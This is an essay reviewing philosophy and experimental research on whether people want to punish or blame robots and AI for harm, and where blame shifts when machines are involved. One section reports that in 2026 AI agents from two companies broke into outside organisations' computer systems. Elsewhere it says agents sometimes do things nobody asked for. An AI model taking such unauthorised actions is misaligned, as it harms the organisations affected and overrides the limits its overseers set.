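The parts robot can apologise for bringing the wrong bolts whether or not it deserves blame, but the question matters more when someone gets hurt. Suppose that over months of deliveries the robot has learned a shortcut that no engineer programmed, and it breaks a worker's leg while taking it. She may want the culprit to suffer. If the robot is not a fitting target for punishment and no person behaved badly enough to deserve it, the result is a *retribution gap*, a harm for which people want to punish someone although nobody deserves it.

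### How the gap is supposed to arise

The term comes from the philosopher John Danaher. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), built on two earlier arguments. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, because their operators lose some control over them and the machines cannot bear responsibility themselves. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons. He argued that a just war requires a morally responsible agent to decide which targets are legitimate, and that highly autonomous weapons undermine this requirement. Danaher thinks Matthias was mostly worried about who would pay for the harm. His own question is who would deserve to suffer for it, and he asks it about everyday robots. Slightly condensed, his argument runs:

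1. When an agent causes harm, people want to punish that agent, or someone responsible for it, because they think the culprit deserves it.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. Neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. The demand for punishment will therefore have no fitting target.

The argument applies only to robots that can do a lot without human input. A remote-controlled drone does not qualify, because people can blame its pilot. Neither does a landmine, which acts alone but can do only one thing. A self-driving car can brake, turn and accelerate in many surroundings, so its makers determine what it does less directly.

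A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian has caused the injury, is to blame for it, and has to pay compensation and go to jail. Danaher argues that these three kinds of responsibility no longer fall on one party when an autonomous robot hits someone. The robot caused the injury but lacks the moral capacities that blame requires, while its makers have those capacities but were too far removed from the injury to be blamed for it.

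Legislators can fix part of this fairly easily. A victim who sues usually has to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is hard if the robot taught itself the dangerous move. But the law can drop that requirement (*strict liability*) or set up an insurance fund. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The worker with the broken leg could then receive compensation without proving that anyone was careless. These changes do not work for retribution, because people who believe punishment must be deserved object to punishing anyone regardless of fault.

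Danaher also holds that people deserve blame only if they intended the harm, recklessly ignored the risk or were grossly negligent, not if they were merely careless. This strict standard matters a good deal to his conclusion, because a looser one would make it easier to find someone to blame.

### Do people want to punish the machine?

Danaher offers three kinds of evidence that people are natural retributivists. People readily see intention behind things that move, they will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's norms, and they choose penalties based more on how blameworthy the offender was than on what would prevent future offences. Nearly all of this evidence concerns punishing other people, though, and the same desire may not extend to machines.

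Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans that question. Each read about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either under human supervision or fully autonomously. They rated the offender on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
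|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People who judged a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that punishment would work as retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from offending again (−0.75), but they thought the machine could learn from its wrongdoing (+0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages. Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines even though they don't expect it to work and would not grant machines what legal punishment would require.

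The averages may make individual people look more contradictory than they are. Ratings of how much to punish the machines had a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with about 1.12 for an even spread across the four answers, so answers must have leaned towards the extremes. Lima and colleagues confirm that a significant number of people assigned no punishment at all. Those who expected punishment to deter the machine also tended to assign more of it (r = .34). Some of the apparent contradiction is therefore disagreement between people who would punish a machine and people who would not, though Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish despite their doubts.

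They suggest that people may be hoping to reform the machine, but in their own data, people who thought a machine could learn from its mistakes assigned it no more punishment than people who thought it couldn't (r = −.02).

Participants also rated the humans and companies that the law could hold liable, such as the manufacturer and the supervisor, and considered all of them responsible and deserving of punishment to a similar degree. They were therefore not punishing the machine in place of people. This counts against the retribution gap, because people who are prepared to punish a manufacturer already have a target, though not necessarily a fair one.

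In experiments by Lee and colleagues, American and Dutch participants on average gave a robot fairly little blame or punishment, and more blame than punishment, although the paper seems to report that people will punish a robot without blaming it. A small humanoid robot called Nao told the story of the runaway mine train as if it had been there, confessing that it had not flipped the switch and that four miners had died. For half the participants, it added that it felt guilty and ashamed. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 108 Americans who watched online gave the robot an average of 3.13 for blame for the deaths and 2.64 for punishment. For 106 Dutch participants, the averages were 2.59 and 2.18.

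*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* bases the claim in its title on a test of whether people's beliefs about the robot's ability to think and feel predicted their ratings. These beliefs predicted punishment in both groups (p = .004 and p = .049) but did not reliably predict blame (p = .07 and p = .30). This helps explain why some people punished more than others, but it does not show whether people preferred punishing to blaming. The finding that people in the laboratory were unwilling to do either has the same weakness, because the tests show only that beliefs about the robot's mind did not predict the answers, and the paper gives no average ratings to show how willing people were.

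People sometimes act on the urge to punish a machine, as well as reporting it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the public wish to punish AI, describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program split a shared sum of money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less. Later they recognised that money means nothing to a computer. The worker with the broken leg might likewise kick the robot and later feel foolish. Danaher is therefore right that some people want to punish machines, but this desire is weaker than the desire to punish humans, and it often fades when people think it over.

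### Can a machine deserve it?

Most philosophers who deny that machines can deserve blame argue that machines cannot respond to moral reasons. One of them, Goetze, writes that blame without a responsible subject is "merely shouting into the void" (quoted in Ungless and colleagues). On this view, the parts robot can detect that it hit someone and change its route, but it cannot understand why breaking a person's leg is worse than denting a trolley.

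Philosophers usually require consciousness, intentions or empathy for moral responsibility. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, objects that this standard is stricter than the one people apply to each other. Gogoshin argues that the ways people actually hold one another responsible reflect and encourage only a more modest kind of agency, which some robots could have. A robot that reliably followed moral rules, if anyone could build one, might then be responsible enough to belong to the moral community. Gogoshin accepts that it would still have deficits, and proposes other ways of holding it to account to make up for them. Lima and colleagues summarise a related view from Daniel Tigard, who sees moral responsibility as a plural and flexible process that can take in new technologies.

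This argument has some merit. A supervisor who tells off a new employee for blocking a fire exit rarely checks whether he feels the moral force of the rule. She wants him to stop, and treats him as responsible if he is able to. But being responsible in this sense is very different from deserving to suffer. Even if Gogoshin and Tigard are right, a robot could be a proper target for a telling-off but not for retribution, and Danaher's claim is only about retribution.

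Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges defend blaming machines on different grounds. They argue that blaming AI systems can serve many of the important functions that blaming people serves. If the worker says in front of her colleagues that the robot should never have cut that corner, she may get its engineers to change it, and she also shows which norm she expects everyone to keep. This answers the complaint that blaming a machine is pointless, but it does not show that the machine deserves blame. Punishing an innocent man, for example, might deter crime even though he does not deserve the punishment.

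Another difficulty is how to punish a machine. Ungless and colleagues describe a proposal by Gabriel Hallevy to adapt human penalties, with deletion in place of execution and work for the public good in place of community service. They doubt that the public would accept these as punishments, partly because people may not see deletion as harmful. It is also unclear who the accused would be. If forty robots in the warehouse run the same software, deleting it from the one that hit the worker would leave thirty-nine copies running, and deleting it from all of them would be more like a product recall than a punishment.

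### Is some person always at fault?

The best objection to the retribution gap is that a person chose to put the robot in the warehouse. Lima and colleagues describe two versions of this objection. Deborah Johnson argues that responsibility gaps arise only if designers allow them, and that designers should take responsibility for their creations in advance. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it.

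Both arguments work well for responsibility in the sense of having to answer for what happened. If the warehouse company put a self-taught robot on a busy floor, it owes the injured worker an explanation and compensation, and it owes everyone else a safer robot. But whether anyone there deserves to go to prison depends on what they knew. If the managers had seen the robot cut corners in testing and sent it out anyway, they were reckless, and the worker can rightly blame them. If they tested it for a year, limited its speed and fixed every fault they found, they may be answerable for the accident without deserving punishment.

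Danaher's claim that neither robots nor their makers will deserve punishment is therefore too general, because some makers will. A gap in which nobody deserves punishment is most likely where everyone took reasonable care. Outsiders may find such cases hard to recognise, since a careless company has an incentive to say that nobody could have foreseen its accident.

Many people can also share the fault. Lee and colleagues point out that many people design, build and maintain a complex robot, so punishing only one of them may be unfair. Ten engineers might each have made a small mistake that was not grossly negligent, but the mistakes together produced a dangerous machine. Similar problems already arise with collapsed bridges and contaminated food, and autonomy makes them worse.

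### If the demand goes unmet

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers should get the punishment they deserve. They can reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped it unjustly, so justice has not failed. According to Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2019), Danaher grants this but still sees three dangers. People may find a scapegoat, they may lose respect for a legal system that ignores their sense of justice, and opponents of retributive punishment may get a chance to argue against it.

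Kraaijeveld mentions a possible example of misdirected anger. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix attacked self-driving vans that a company was testing, although the vans had not killed anyone. They threw rocks at the vans, slashed their tyres, and braked hard in front of them. Kraaijeveld describes this as apparent retaliation, but some of the attackers may have just disliked having experimental vehicles on their streets.

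Kraaijeveld's main reply to Danaher is that the desire for retribution does not justify acting on it. Drawing on work by Isaac Wiegman, he argues that anger evolved because punishment had useful effects, such as deterring harm. An angry person nevertheless feels that punishment is right whatever its effects. Evolution would have produced this feeling even if it were mistaken, so the feeling is not evidence that punishment is right apart from its effects. He concludes that people should control their retributive intuitions about robots, much as they can learn to control an unwanted bias.

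This argument removes one reason for believing in retribution, but it does not show that retribution is wrong, since a retributivist might have reasons that don't rely on anger. Danaher's prediction also largely stands, because the risk of scapegoats remains if people keep wanting a culprit even after philosophers tell them the desire is unjustified.

Evidence could partly settle whether people can control the desire to punish a robot or redirect it to a better target. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot necessarily choose to draw satisfaction from anything other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If so, fining the robot's manufacturer may give the worker with the broken leg little satisfaction. Ungless and colleagues call this possible shortfall a "satisfaction gap" and think nobody yet knows how large it is. Lima and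 colleagues likewise leave open whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish its machine. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that a court had fined the manufacturer, then asking all participants what should happen to the robot.

### When jurors have to leave the machine out

Courts already have to do something like what Kraaijeveld recommends, because they cannot legally find a machine at fault. The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows who might bear the machine's share of the fault. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Beforehand, the researchers taught them that an act counts as fault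 only if it showed a lack of reasonable care, made a difference to the outcome and led to a foreseeable kind of harm.

The 36% who faulted the AI did so in at least one of their two cases. Of the 389 individual verdicts, 97 (about 25%) gave the AI some fault. One participant gave it 65% because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Faulting the AI seems to have been largely unrelated to believing that AI has a mind. Participants also rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure, and these ratings were at most weakly related to the fault they assigned (correlations of .12 and .11, neither clearly different from zero). They might have rated the systems in the cases differently.

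Three participants started from exactly the same percentages in the manuscript case, but divided the fault differently once they had to leave the AI out:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B kept the other three in the same proportions and scaled them up to fill the space:

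new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

Under this formula, the company's share is 100 × 40 ÷ 85, or about 47. Juror C gave the victim and the user more than the formula would, and cut the company's share below its starting level.

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean fault moving from the AI to the victim or the user, and they measure it by two standards. Under the stricter one, the company should take over all of the AI's fault, as it did in Juror A's verdict. By that standard, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Under the more lenient standard, Juror B's scaling is acceptable, and only verdicts that went beyond it, like Juror C's, count as leakage. By that standard, fault leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The other two are excluded because they had given the AI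 all the fault, and the scaling formula does not work in that case.

The lower figure is the better estimate of how often people actively shifted the AI's fault to the victim or the user. The higher one depends on a view about who ought to pay. Nguyen and colleagues give reasons for that view, including that an employer has to take on an employee's whole share of liability, but they do not fully commit to it. American courts commonly use Juror B's method when one of several defendants cannot pay, so it is odd to count it as a leak. The researchers also wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. About a quarter of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from those cases, and jurors who moved the AI's fault to the user there may just have been following the facts.

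The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. The researchers did show participants their earlier answers so that forgetting them would not cause changes. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none discussed the case with other jurors, as they would on a real jury.

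Shifting even a small share of the fault to a victim can matter a great deal to her. If the harm cost her $100,000 and the jury puts 1% of the fault on her, she loses $1,000 under *comparative negligence*, the most common kind of rule in the study, but gets nothing under *contributory negligence*. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a victim should be able to collect everything she is owed from any company or user that handled the AI carelessly. This would protect her when fault shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to her.

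Some participants reasoned as the researchers thought a court might. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

### The person standing nearest

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a machine they could barely control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

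Suppose the warehouse gives each worker an emergency stop button for the parts robot. The robot cuts its corner and half a second later hits someone. An investigator writes in the accident report that the nearest worker failed to press her button. That is true, but nobody could have pressed it in time. The button gave her a duty to prevent the accident but not the ability, and blame for an accident normally requires both.

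Not every operator who gets the blame is in a crumple zone. If the worker had watched the robot cut corners all morning and said nothing, some of the blame would be fair. To show that someone is in a crumple zone, a researcher has to compare the blame that person receives with the control they had. In the loan experiments, people held a human more responsible beside an AI than beside a colleague. This suggests a crumple zone, but the experiments left it unclear how much control the human had.

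The mock-juror results fit Elish's idea only in part. Jurors shifted fault to users, the people nearest the machine, but some of those users had made real choices, such as giving an unpublished manuscript to an AI system without understanding what would happen to it. Jurors also shifted fault to victims, who were not operating anything. If jurors need to assign a machine's share of the fault to someone else, they may assign it to people simply because they were close to the accident.

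### Companies and their machines in 2026

Stuart and Kneer expected companies to want to offload responsibility onto machines. Companies can use algorithms to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for, which Ungless and colleagues call *agency laundering*, a term from Rubel and co-authors. Their example is Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. The airline lost the case, and the ruling made it as responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot as for the content of its website.

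A harder test came in 2026, when, as Nguyen and colleagues note, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Either company could have said, somewhat plausibly, that the machine had acted by itself. In public, however, Anthropic said that its agents' break-ins had happened during misconfigured tests, and OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that its response had not been good enough.

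Neither company's statement blames the AI, so these two statements do not support the prediction that companies would offload responsibility onto their machines. Anthropic points to the set-up of the tests, which may play down what the agents did or may simply be accurate. OpenAI accepts criticism of how it responded, but that does not necessarily mean it accepts fault for the original intrusion.

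A company that sells AI agents has a commercial reason to blame a misconfigured test, which someone can fix, rather than let customers think its agents do as they please. An airline defending itself against a customer's claim doesn't sell chatbots, and could save money by blaming one. Companies that use AI may therefore be more tempted to blame it than companies that make it. Two statements and one court case are too few to establish this, and a company may explain itself differently to an inquiry than when someone sues it.

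The law also affects how tempting it is to blame a machine. Ungless and colleagues describe an argument by Joanna Bryson and co-authors that, if AI systems could bear legal responsibility, companies could assign it to a machine whose punishment would achieve nothing. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch propose instead that every AI system should have an official "responsible person" who would be liable for crimes the AI commits. The warehouse company would then have to name someone before the parts robot's first shift. The injured worker could hold that person to account, but whether this was fair would depend on whom the company chose. A manager who can take the robot off the floor could reasonably accept the role. It would be unfair to name a shift supervisor who had no say in which robot the company bought or how fast it drove, because the supervisor would take the blame for other people's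 decisions.

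## What changes as machines approach human-level ability

Stuart and Kneer made a prediction, but each experiment on blame has tested only how people saw machines at the time. Whether the findings apply to better machines depends on what improves. A robot can get better at its job without gaining any freedom, and can also become so good that the worker beside it no longer knows when to correct it.

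### What "human-level" means

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines ability with autonomy. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, separates the two. It ranks ability against skilled adults, so a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. It ranks autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to independent agent. Under this scheme, a company could still use a human-level system as a tool.

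Definitions also affect forecasts. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

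As of late 2026, software agents match or beat skilled professionals at some specialised work, including parts of programming and mathematics. They are less dependable on long jobs and sometimes do things nobody asked for. Researchers disagree about whether such uneven ability already counts as human-level. Among those who think it doesn't, some expect human-level AI within a few years and others not before the middle of the century. Physical robots such as Digit, which repeats one sequence for hours, are much further behind. Many definitions of human-level AI leave out physical work, so it could arrive while the parts robot still struggles with smudged labels.

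### The prediction as an argument

Stuart and Kneer don't spell out why ability should lead to blame. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. As a machine becomes more able, people will think that it acts more independently, has more of a mind and could more easily have prevented harm.
2. People blame an agent more when they believe these things about it.
3. People will therefore blame machines more as machines become more able.

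In *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019), Bigman, Waytz and colleagues similarly expect people to hold robots more responsible as robots become more autonomous. They think how autonomous a robot seems may matter more than how long it can actually run without human control. The table lists the features they consider important, their reasons, and an assessment of whether greater ability would bring each feature.

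| Feature | Why it should make people hold a robot responsible | Does greater ability bring it? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | An agent has to know that its act is harmful, which is why people excuse a young child who fires a gun | Usually, since a better robot can tell a person from a trolley |
| Intention | An agent that selects its own goals seems to mean what it does | Only if someone lets it choose |
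| Free will | A robot that people can't predict seems freer | Not necessarily |
| Human likeness | A humanlike face, voice or body suggests a mind | No, because designers choose these |
| Capacity for harm | Damage makes people look for an agent who intended it | Often, if the robot becomes stronger or controls more |

These predictions come from a short theoretical article, and much of the research behind them is about how people judge each other. The prediction about free will is doubtful. Bigman and colleagues expect neural networks to make robots seem freer because neither programmers nor onlookers can easily see how such software reaches its decisions. But the worker sees only what the robot delivers, and if it brings the right bolts every day for a year, she will find it more predictable than the clumsy one it replaced.

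According to Bigman and colleagues, people who see suffering look for a person to hold responsible, and if they can't find one, they turn to other agents, such as corporations or gods. A more dangerous robot might therefore attract extra blame mainly when no human is an obvious culprit.

### Able machines under orders

People give more autonomy to machines that do well, so ability and autonomy often increase together. But a skilled robot might have to follow a route its supervisor sets, while a crude one moves around the warehouse unsupervised. If people place more blame on robots with more autonomy, they could blame the crude robot more than the skilled one.

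Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories come close to testing this, because the AI is equally skilled in all of them and only its freedom changes. People blamed the AI more when it chose to hack the accounts than when it was following orders, and they also thought it better able to foresee the losses (69 against 52 out of 100). Freedom can apparently make a machine seem more perceptive. If people in an experiment blame "smarter" machines more, part of the reason may therefore be that those machines seem freer. The effect on foresight is uncertain, though, because it was no longer significant when the story included the AI's developer.

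In the first of these studies, participants also explained their judgements, and about 20% of the explanations mentioned autonomy, while only 6% mentioned capability. This is only weak evidence that capability doesn't matter, because everyone read about the same AI and had little reason to comment on how capable it was.

People may hold a robot more responsible simply because it acts autonomously. *Who Should I Blame?*, a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, compared a robot that behaved autonomously with one that did not. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), people gave the autonomous robot more of the blame or credit even if its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the outcome.

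Yet people can hold even a machine with almost no freedom partly responsible. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared two car warning systems, neither of which drove the car. People divided responsibility between the driver and the system when the system used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both as tools. This supports the prediction because it suggests that seeming intelligent is enough. But people may have inferred more than intelligence from the label "AI", and responsibility for an accident is a broader notion than fault.

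To separate the effects of ability and freedom, researchers could describe robots that differ in whether they can recognise a blocked walkway and whether they pick their own route or follow the supervisor's. The 2021 prediction holds only if people blame the more able robot more even when both robots have the same freedom. If only freedom mattered, future blame would depend largely on how much of it employers gave AI agents. Employers might give capable agents more freedom because checking every step is expensive, or less because a capable agent can do more damage. And if people still see AI as bound by its instructions, as Nyilasy and colleagues think they do now, it could improve for years without people blaming it much more.

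### Seeing a mind in the machine

There is fairly good evidence that attributing a mind to an AI makes people blame it more. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app labelling a man's Black friends as gorillas. Participants rated how far the AI could plan, intend and feel, then assigned 40% of the responsibility to the programmers, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and only 8% to the AI.

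People who saw more mind in the AI assigned it more responsibility. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. If that pattern held as perceptions of AI changed, a three-point rise would bring the AI's share to about 19%, still less than half of what the programmers received. But differences between people may not predict changes over time.

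These ratings could not show whether seeing a mind in an AI caused people to blame it, so Joo's later experiments varied how much of a mind people saw. Some participants read about an AI called Tay that decided who got vaccines first. The story described Tay as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Others read about the same system without these details. Joo reports that seeing more of a mind in an AI led people to blame it more.

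This supports the second step of the argument but not the first. Giving a program a dog and a taste for coffee doesn't make it better at allocating vaccines. If designers can use a few personal details to make people see a mind in a program, blame could rise without any gain in ability, and a company could avoid that rise by giving a very capable system no name or personality. In an earlier experiment on physical robots by Hinds and colleagues, also described in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people similarly blamed a humanlike robot for a failure more than they blamed a machinelike one.

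Researchers also disagree about which mental capacities affect blame. In Joo's first study, each additional point on the scale for perceived feelings predicted a 4.1-point increase in the AI's share of responsibility, compared with 1.0 for perceived ability to plan and intend. The average rating for feelings was only 1.6 out of 7, so this result may depend on a minority of participants who were unusually ready to see AI as a person. Kneer and Stuart found no effect of giving their robot something like emotions. If feelings matter most, better planning and reasoning would raise blame less than the prediction implies.

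Joo collected these data in January and February 2022, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Later findings are mixed on how much of a mind people attribute to AI. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most Americans thought there was at least some chance that large language models have conscious experience. By contrast, 66% of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment gave the AI systems they use the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure.

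These results can both be true, since someone may allow a slight possibility of experience and still rate a chatbot's pain at zero. They don't show a decline between 2024 and 2026, because the studies asked different people different questions, and measuring a trend would require repeating the same question with comparable samples. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares forecasts by AI researchers and the public. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates, which were higher for later dates. These forecasts show what people expect of future machines, but the argument depends on whether people see more mind in today's machines than in older ones, which the forecasts don't measure.

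### When people expect more

A worker may forgive a new colleague for looking in the wrong bin, but not one with ten years' experience. According to the path model, she blames the experienced colleague more because he was better able to avoid the mistake. If people judge machines the same way, improving a machine should increase how much they blame it for each error it still makes.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from driving. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in the UK six traffic incidents, each with three possible outcomes, from a near miss to a crash with injuries. Half read that the driver was an "advanced autonomous computer system with an impeccable safety record", and half that it was an experienced person. In five of the six incidents, people blamed the machine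 more than the person for the same behaviour and result.

In the remaining incident, involving a bus, they blamed the human much more. A second experiment suggested this was because people thought a human driver was more likely to have seen the danger coming. They therefore seem to judge each driver by what they think that kind of driver does well, rather than simply setting a higher standard for machines. If so, blame would rise unevenly as machines improve. People might blame the parts robot more for misreading a label, but they might not blame it more for failing to guess that a tired colleague was about to step backwards until they believed robots could guess such things.

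People may also be slow to let machines use judgement. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026) that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvres, made to avoid a danger or keep traffic moving, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through. For legal manoeuvres, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. This fits the suggestion by Malle and his co-authors that people accept fewer excuses from machines. It also creates a difficulty for designers, because human-level ability would include knowing when to bend a rule.

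*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will perform flawlessly, which makes any error, even the first, look like proof of a deeper fault. It cites an experiment in which people saw a human and an algorithm make identical forecasting errors but abandoned the algorithm more readily, even when it was the better forecaster.

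One machine's error can also damage the reputation of others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that people judged AIs as a group more harshly than humans as a group for the behaviour of one member. The paper suggests this is because people have little experience of how AIs differ, and expect them to be more competent and less immoral than humans. The generalisation is sometimes sensible, because a fault in one robot, unlike a fault in one human employee, is good evidence of the same fault in others that run the same software.

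The type of error, as well as the number, affects how people judge an AI. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), two earlier studies found that people lower their estimate of a system's accuracy more when it fails at an "easy" task than at a hard one. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that detects people for driverless trains. Their ratings fell by 28.8 points when the AI missed people in ways that seemed plausible, and by a further 12.3 points when the misses seemed implausible.

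The same tasks aren't necessarily easy for both machines and people. A robot that plans a week of deliveries perfectly might still confuse a bolt with a screw in poor lighting. To a worker, this would look like an expert making a beginner's mistake, and she might blame the robot more than she would blame an obviously limited one.

Conversation can raise expectations too. The review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) argues that workers expect most from robots that talk like people but don't look like them. It describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which a robot chatted with people before a task and then made errors. People ended up trusting it less than they trusted a robot that had not chatted.

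Not every study finds harsher reactions to machines. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' reactions to tutors they believed were human or AI. The students reported five substantive mistakes by each kind of tutor, such as marking a correct answer wrong, and their reactions did not differ consistently. One student put an AI's mistake down to poor memory, and another excused a human's because "We humans make mistakes". With so few mistakes, the study could easily have missed a difference, and a poor tutoring session does much less harm than a car crash.

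Ability can also make an error easier to forgive. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (2023) uses the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory that people consider who controlled the cause of a failure and whether that cause will last. A worker might see a capable robot's rare mistake as a passing lapse and keep relying on the robot, but see the same mistake by a less capable robot as typical.

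A better robot also makes fewer errors. Suppose a worker gives a crude robot 2 points of blame for each of its 20 errors a month, and gives its expert replacement 5 points for each of 4 errors. Blame per error more than doubles, but the monthly total falls from 40 to 20. The 2021 prediction doesn't distinguish between blame per error and total blame, although the worker would probably notice the total, and an accident investigator would probably look at the single error.

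### Correcting a machine that knows more

The worker can correct the parts robot today because she can see that the bolts are the wrong size. If it starts planning the order in which she assembles parts, she may dislike the plan without knowing whether a better one exists. She could then defer to the robot, overrule it when it is right, or wait and judge the result.

People often defer to a system more than its accuracy justifies. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) studied people who received advice from an AI about who was lying. Some of the AI advisers were right only 20% or 40% of the time. People who weren't told this expected those advisers to be more accurate than they were, though their expectations of a high-quality adviser were about right. People's confidence in their own guesses was higher than the poor advisers' true accuracy, so they would have had good reason to rely on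 themselves if they had known the figures. An employer could easily apply this by showing workers how often the robot has been right at each kind of task.

People also overrule machines that are right. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) again concerned lie detection, which people generally do badly. Participants moved further from the AI's score if they thought that they themselves (a correlation of .34) or the average person (.29) were better than the AI. Those who had worked with a less accurate AI rated it lower, so they did notice its accuracy to some extent. But their willingness to overrule it depended partly on their opinion of themselves, which may not match their skill.

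People judging cases in their own field may do better. In a 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, who were mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations much less than correct ones, even before anyone had told them which were which. But distrusting advice is easier than finding the right answer, and a more capable system might make errors that are harder to spot.

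Even a person whose judgement stays exactly the same will give worse corrections as the machine improves. Suppose the worker catches 80% of the robot's wrong decisions and mistakenly objects to 10% of its right ones. In every 100 decisions:

| Robot's accuracy | Wrong decisions she corrects | Right decisions she overrules | Share of her corrections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 6 | 84% |
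| 90% | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| 98% | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |

Her corrections become less reliable only because there are fewer errors to catch. The figures are invented, and she would hardly ever object wrongly about something as easy to check as a bolt. A 10% rate of mistaken objections is more believable for a delivery plan. She might object less often, but then she would also let more real errors through.

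This is a serious problem for robots that learn from corrections. Physical Intelligence's software treats every correction as a good example, which makes sense only while the person is better at the task than the robot. At 98% accuracy, a robot that accepted all of this worker's corrections would mostly learn her mistakes. It would have to weigh each correction as evidence, perhaps by asking for her reason or comparing the results of both plans.

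A person working with a robot near human-level ability would still have useful things to tell it. She knows whether the finished part fits, whether the plan leaves her time to eat, and whether she wants a robot passing behind her while she uses a drill. Some of these are facts about her own work and preferences, which she will know better than the robot however capable it becomes. Evaluative feedback will therefore probably stay useful for longer than correction. But giving it pushes her towards judging the robot by results, which may depend on luck.

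The prediction that people will want to give robot teammates feedback may still hold as robots become more capable, but the feedback may change. After an accident involving a robot with limited ability, a worker can often say what it should have done and has little reason to blame it. With a much more capable robot, she may be convinced that it could have avoided the accident but have no idea how, so she might blame it more and correct it less.

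### Where the blame could go

People could come to blame the machines themselves more. If people judge autonomous machines by human standards, as Meier and colleagues concluded, blame may rise simply because people accept that more machines are autonomous. Bigman and colleagues warn that this would help owners, because the more people blame the agent that directly did the harm, the less they blame whoever directed it. The best evidence of such a rise would come from giving the same story to comparable groups every few years. The story would have to describe the machine's freedom in the same words each time, and participants would have to rate the machine's blame on a separate scale. If those ratings kept rising, the likely cause would be a change in what people think machines can do.

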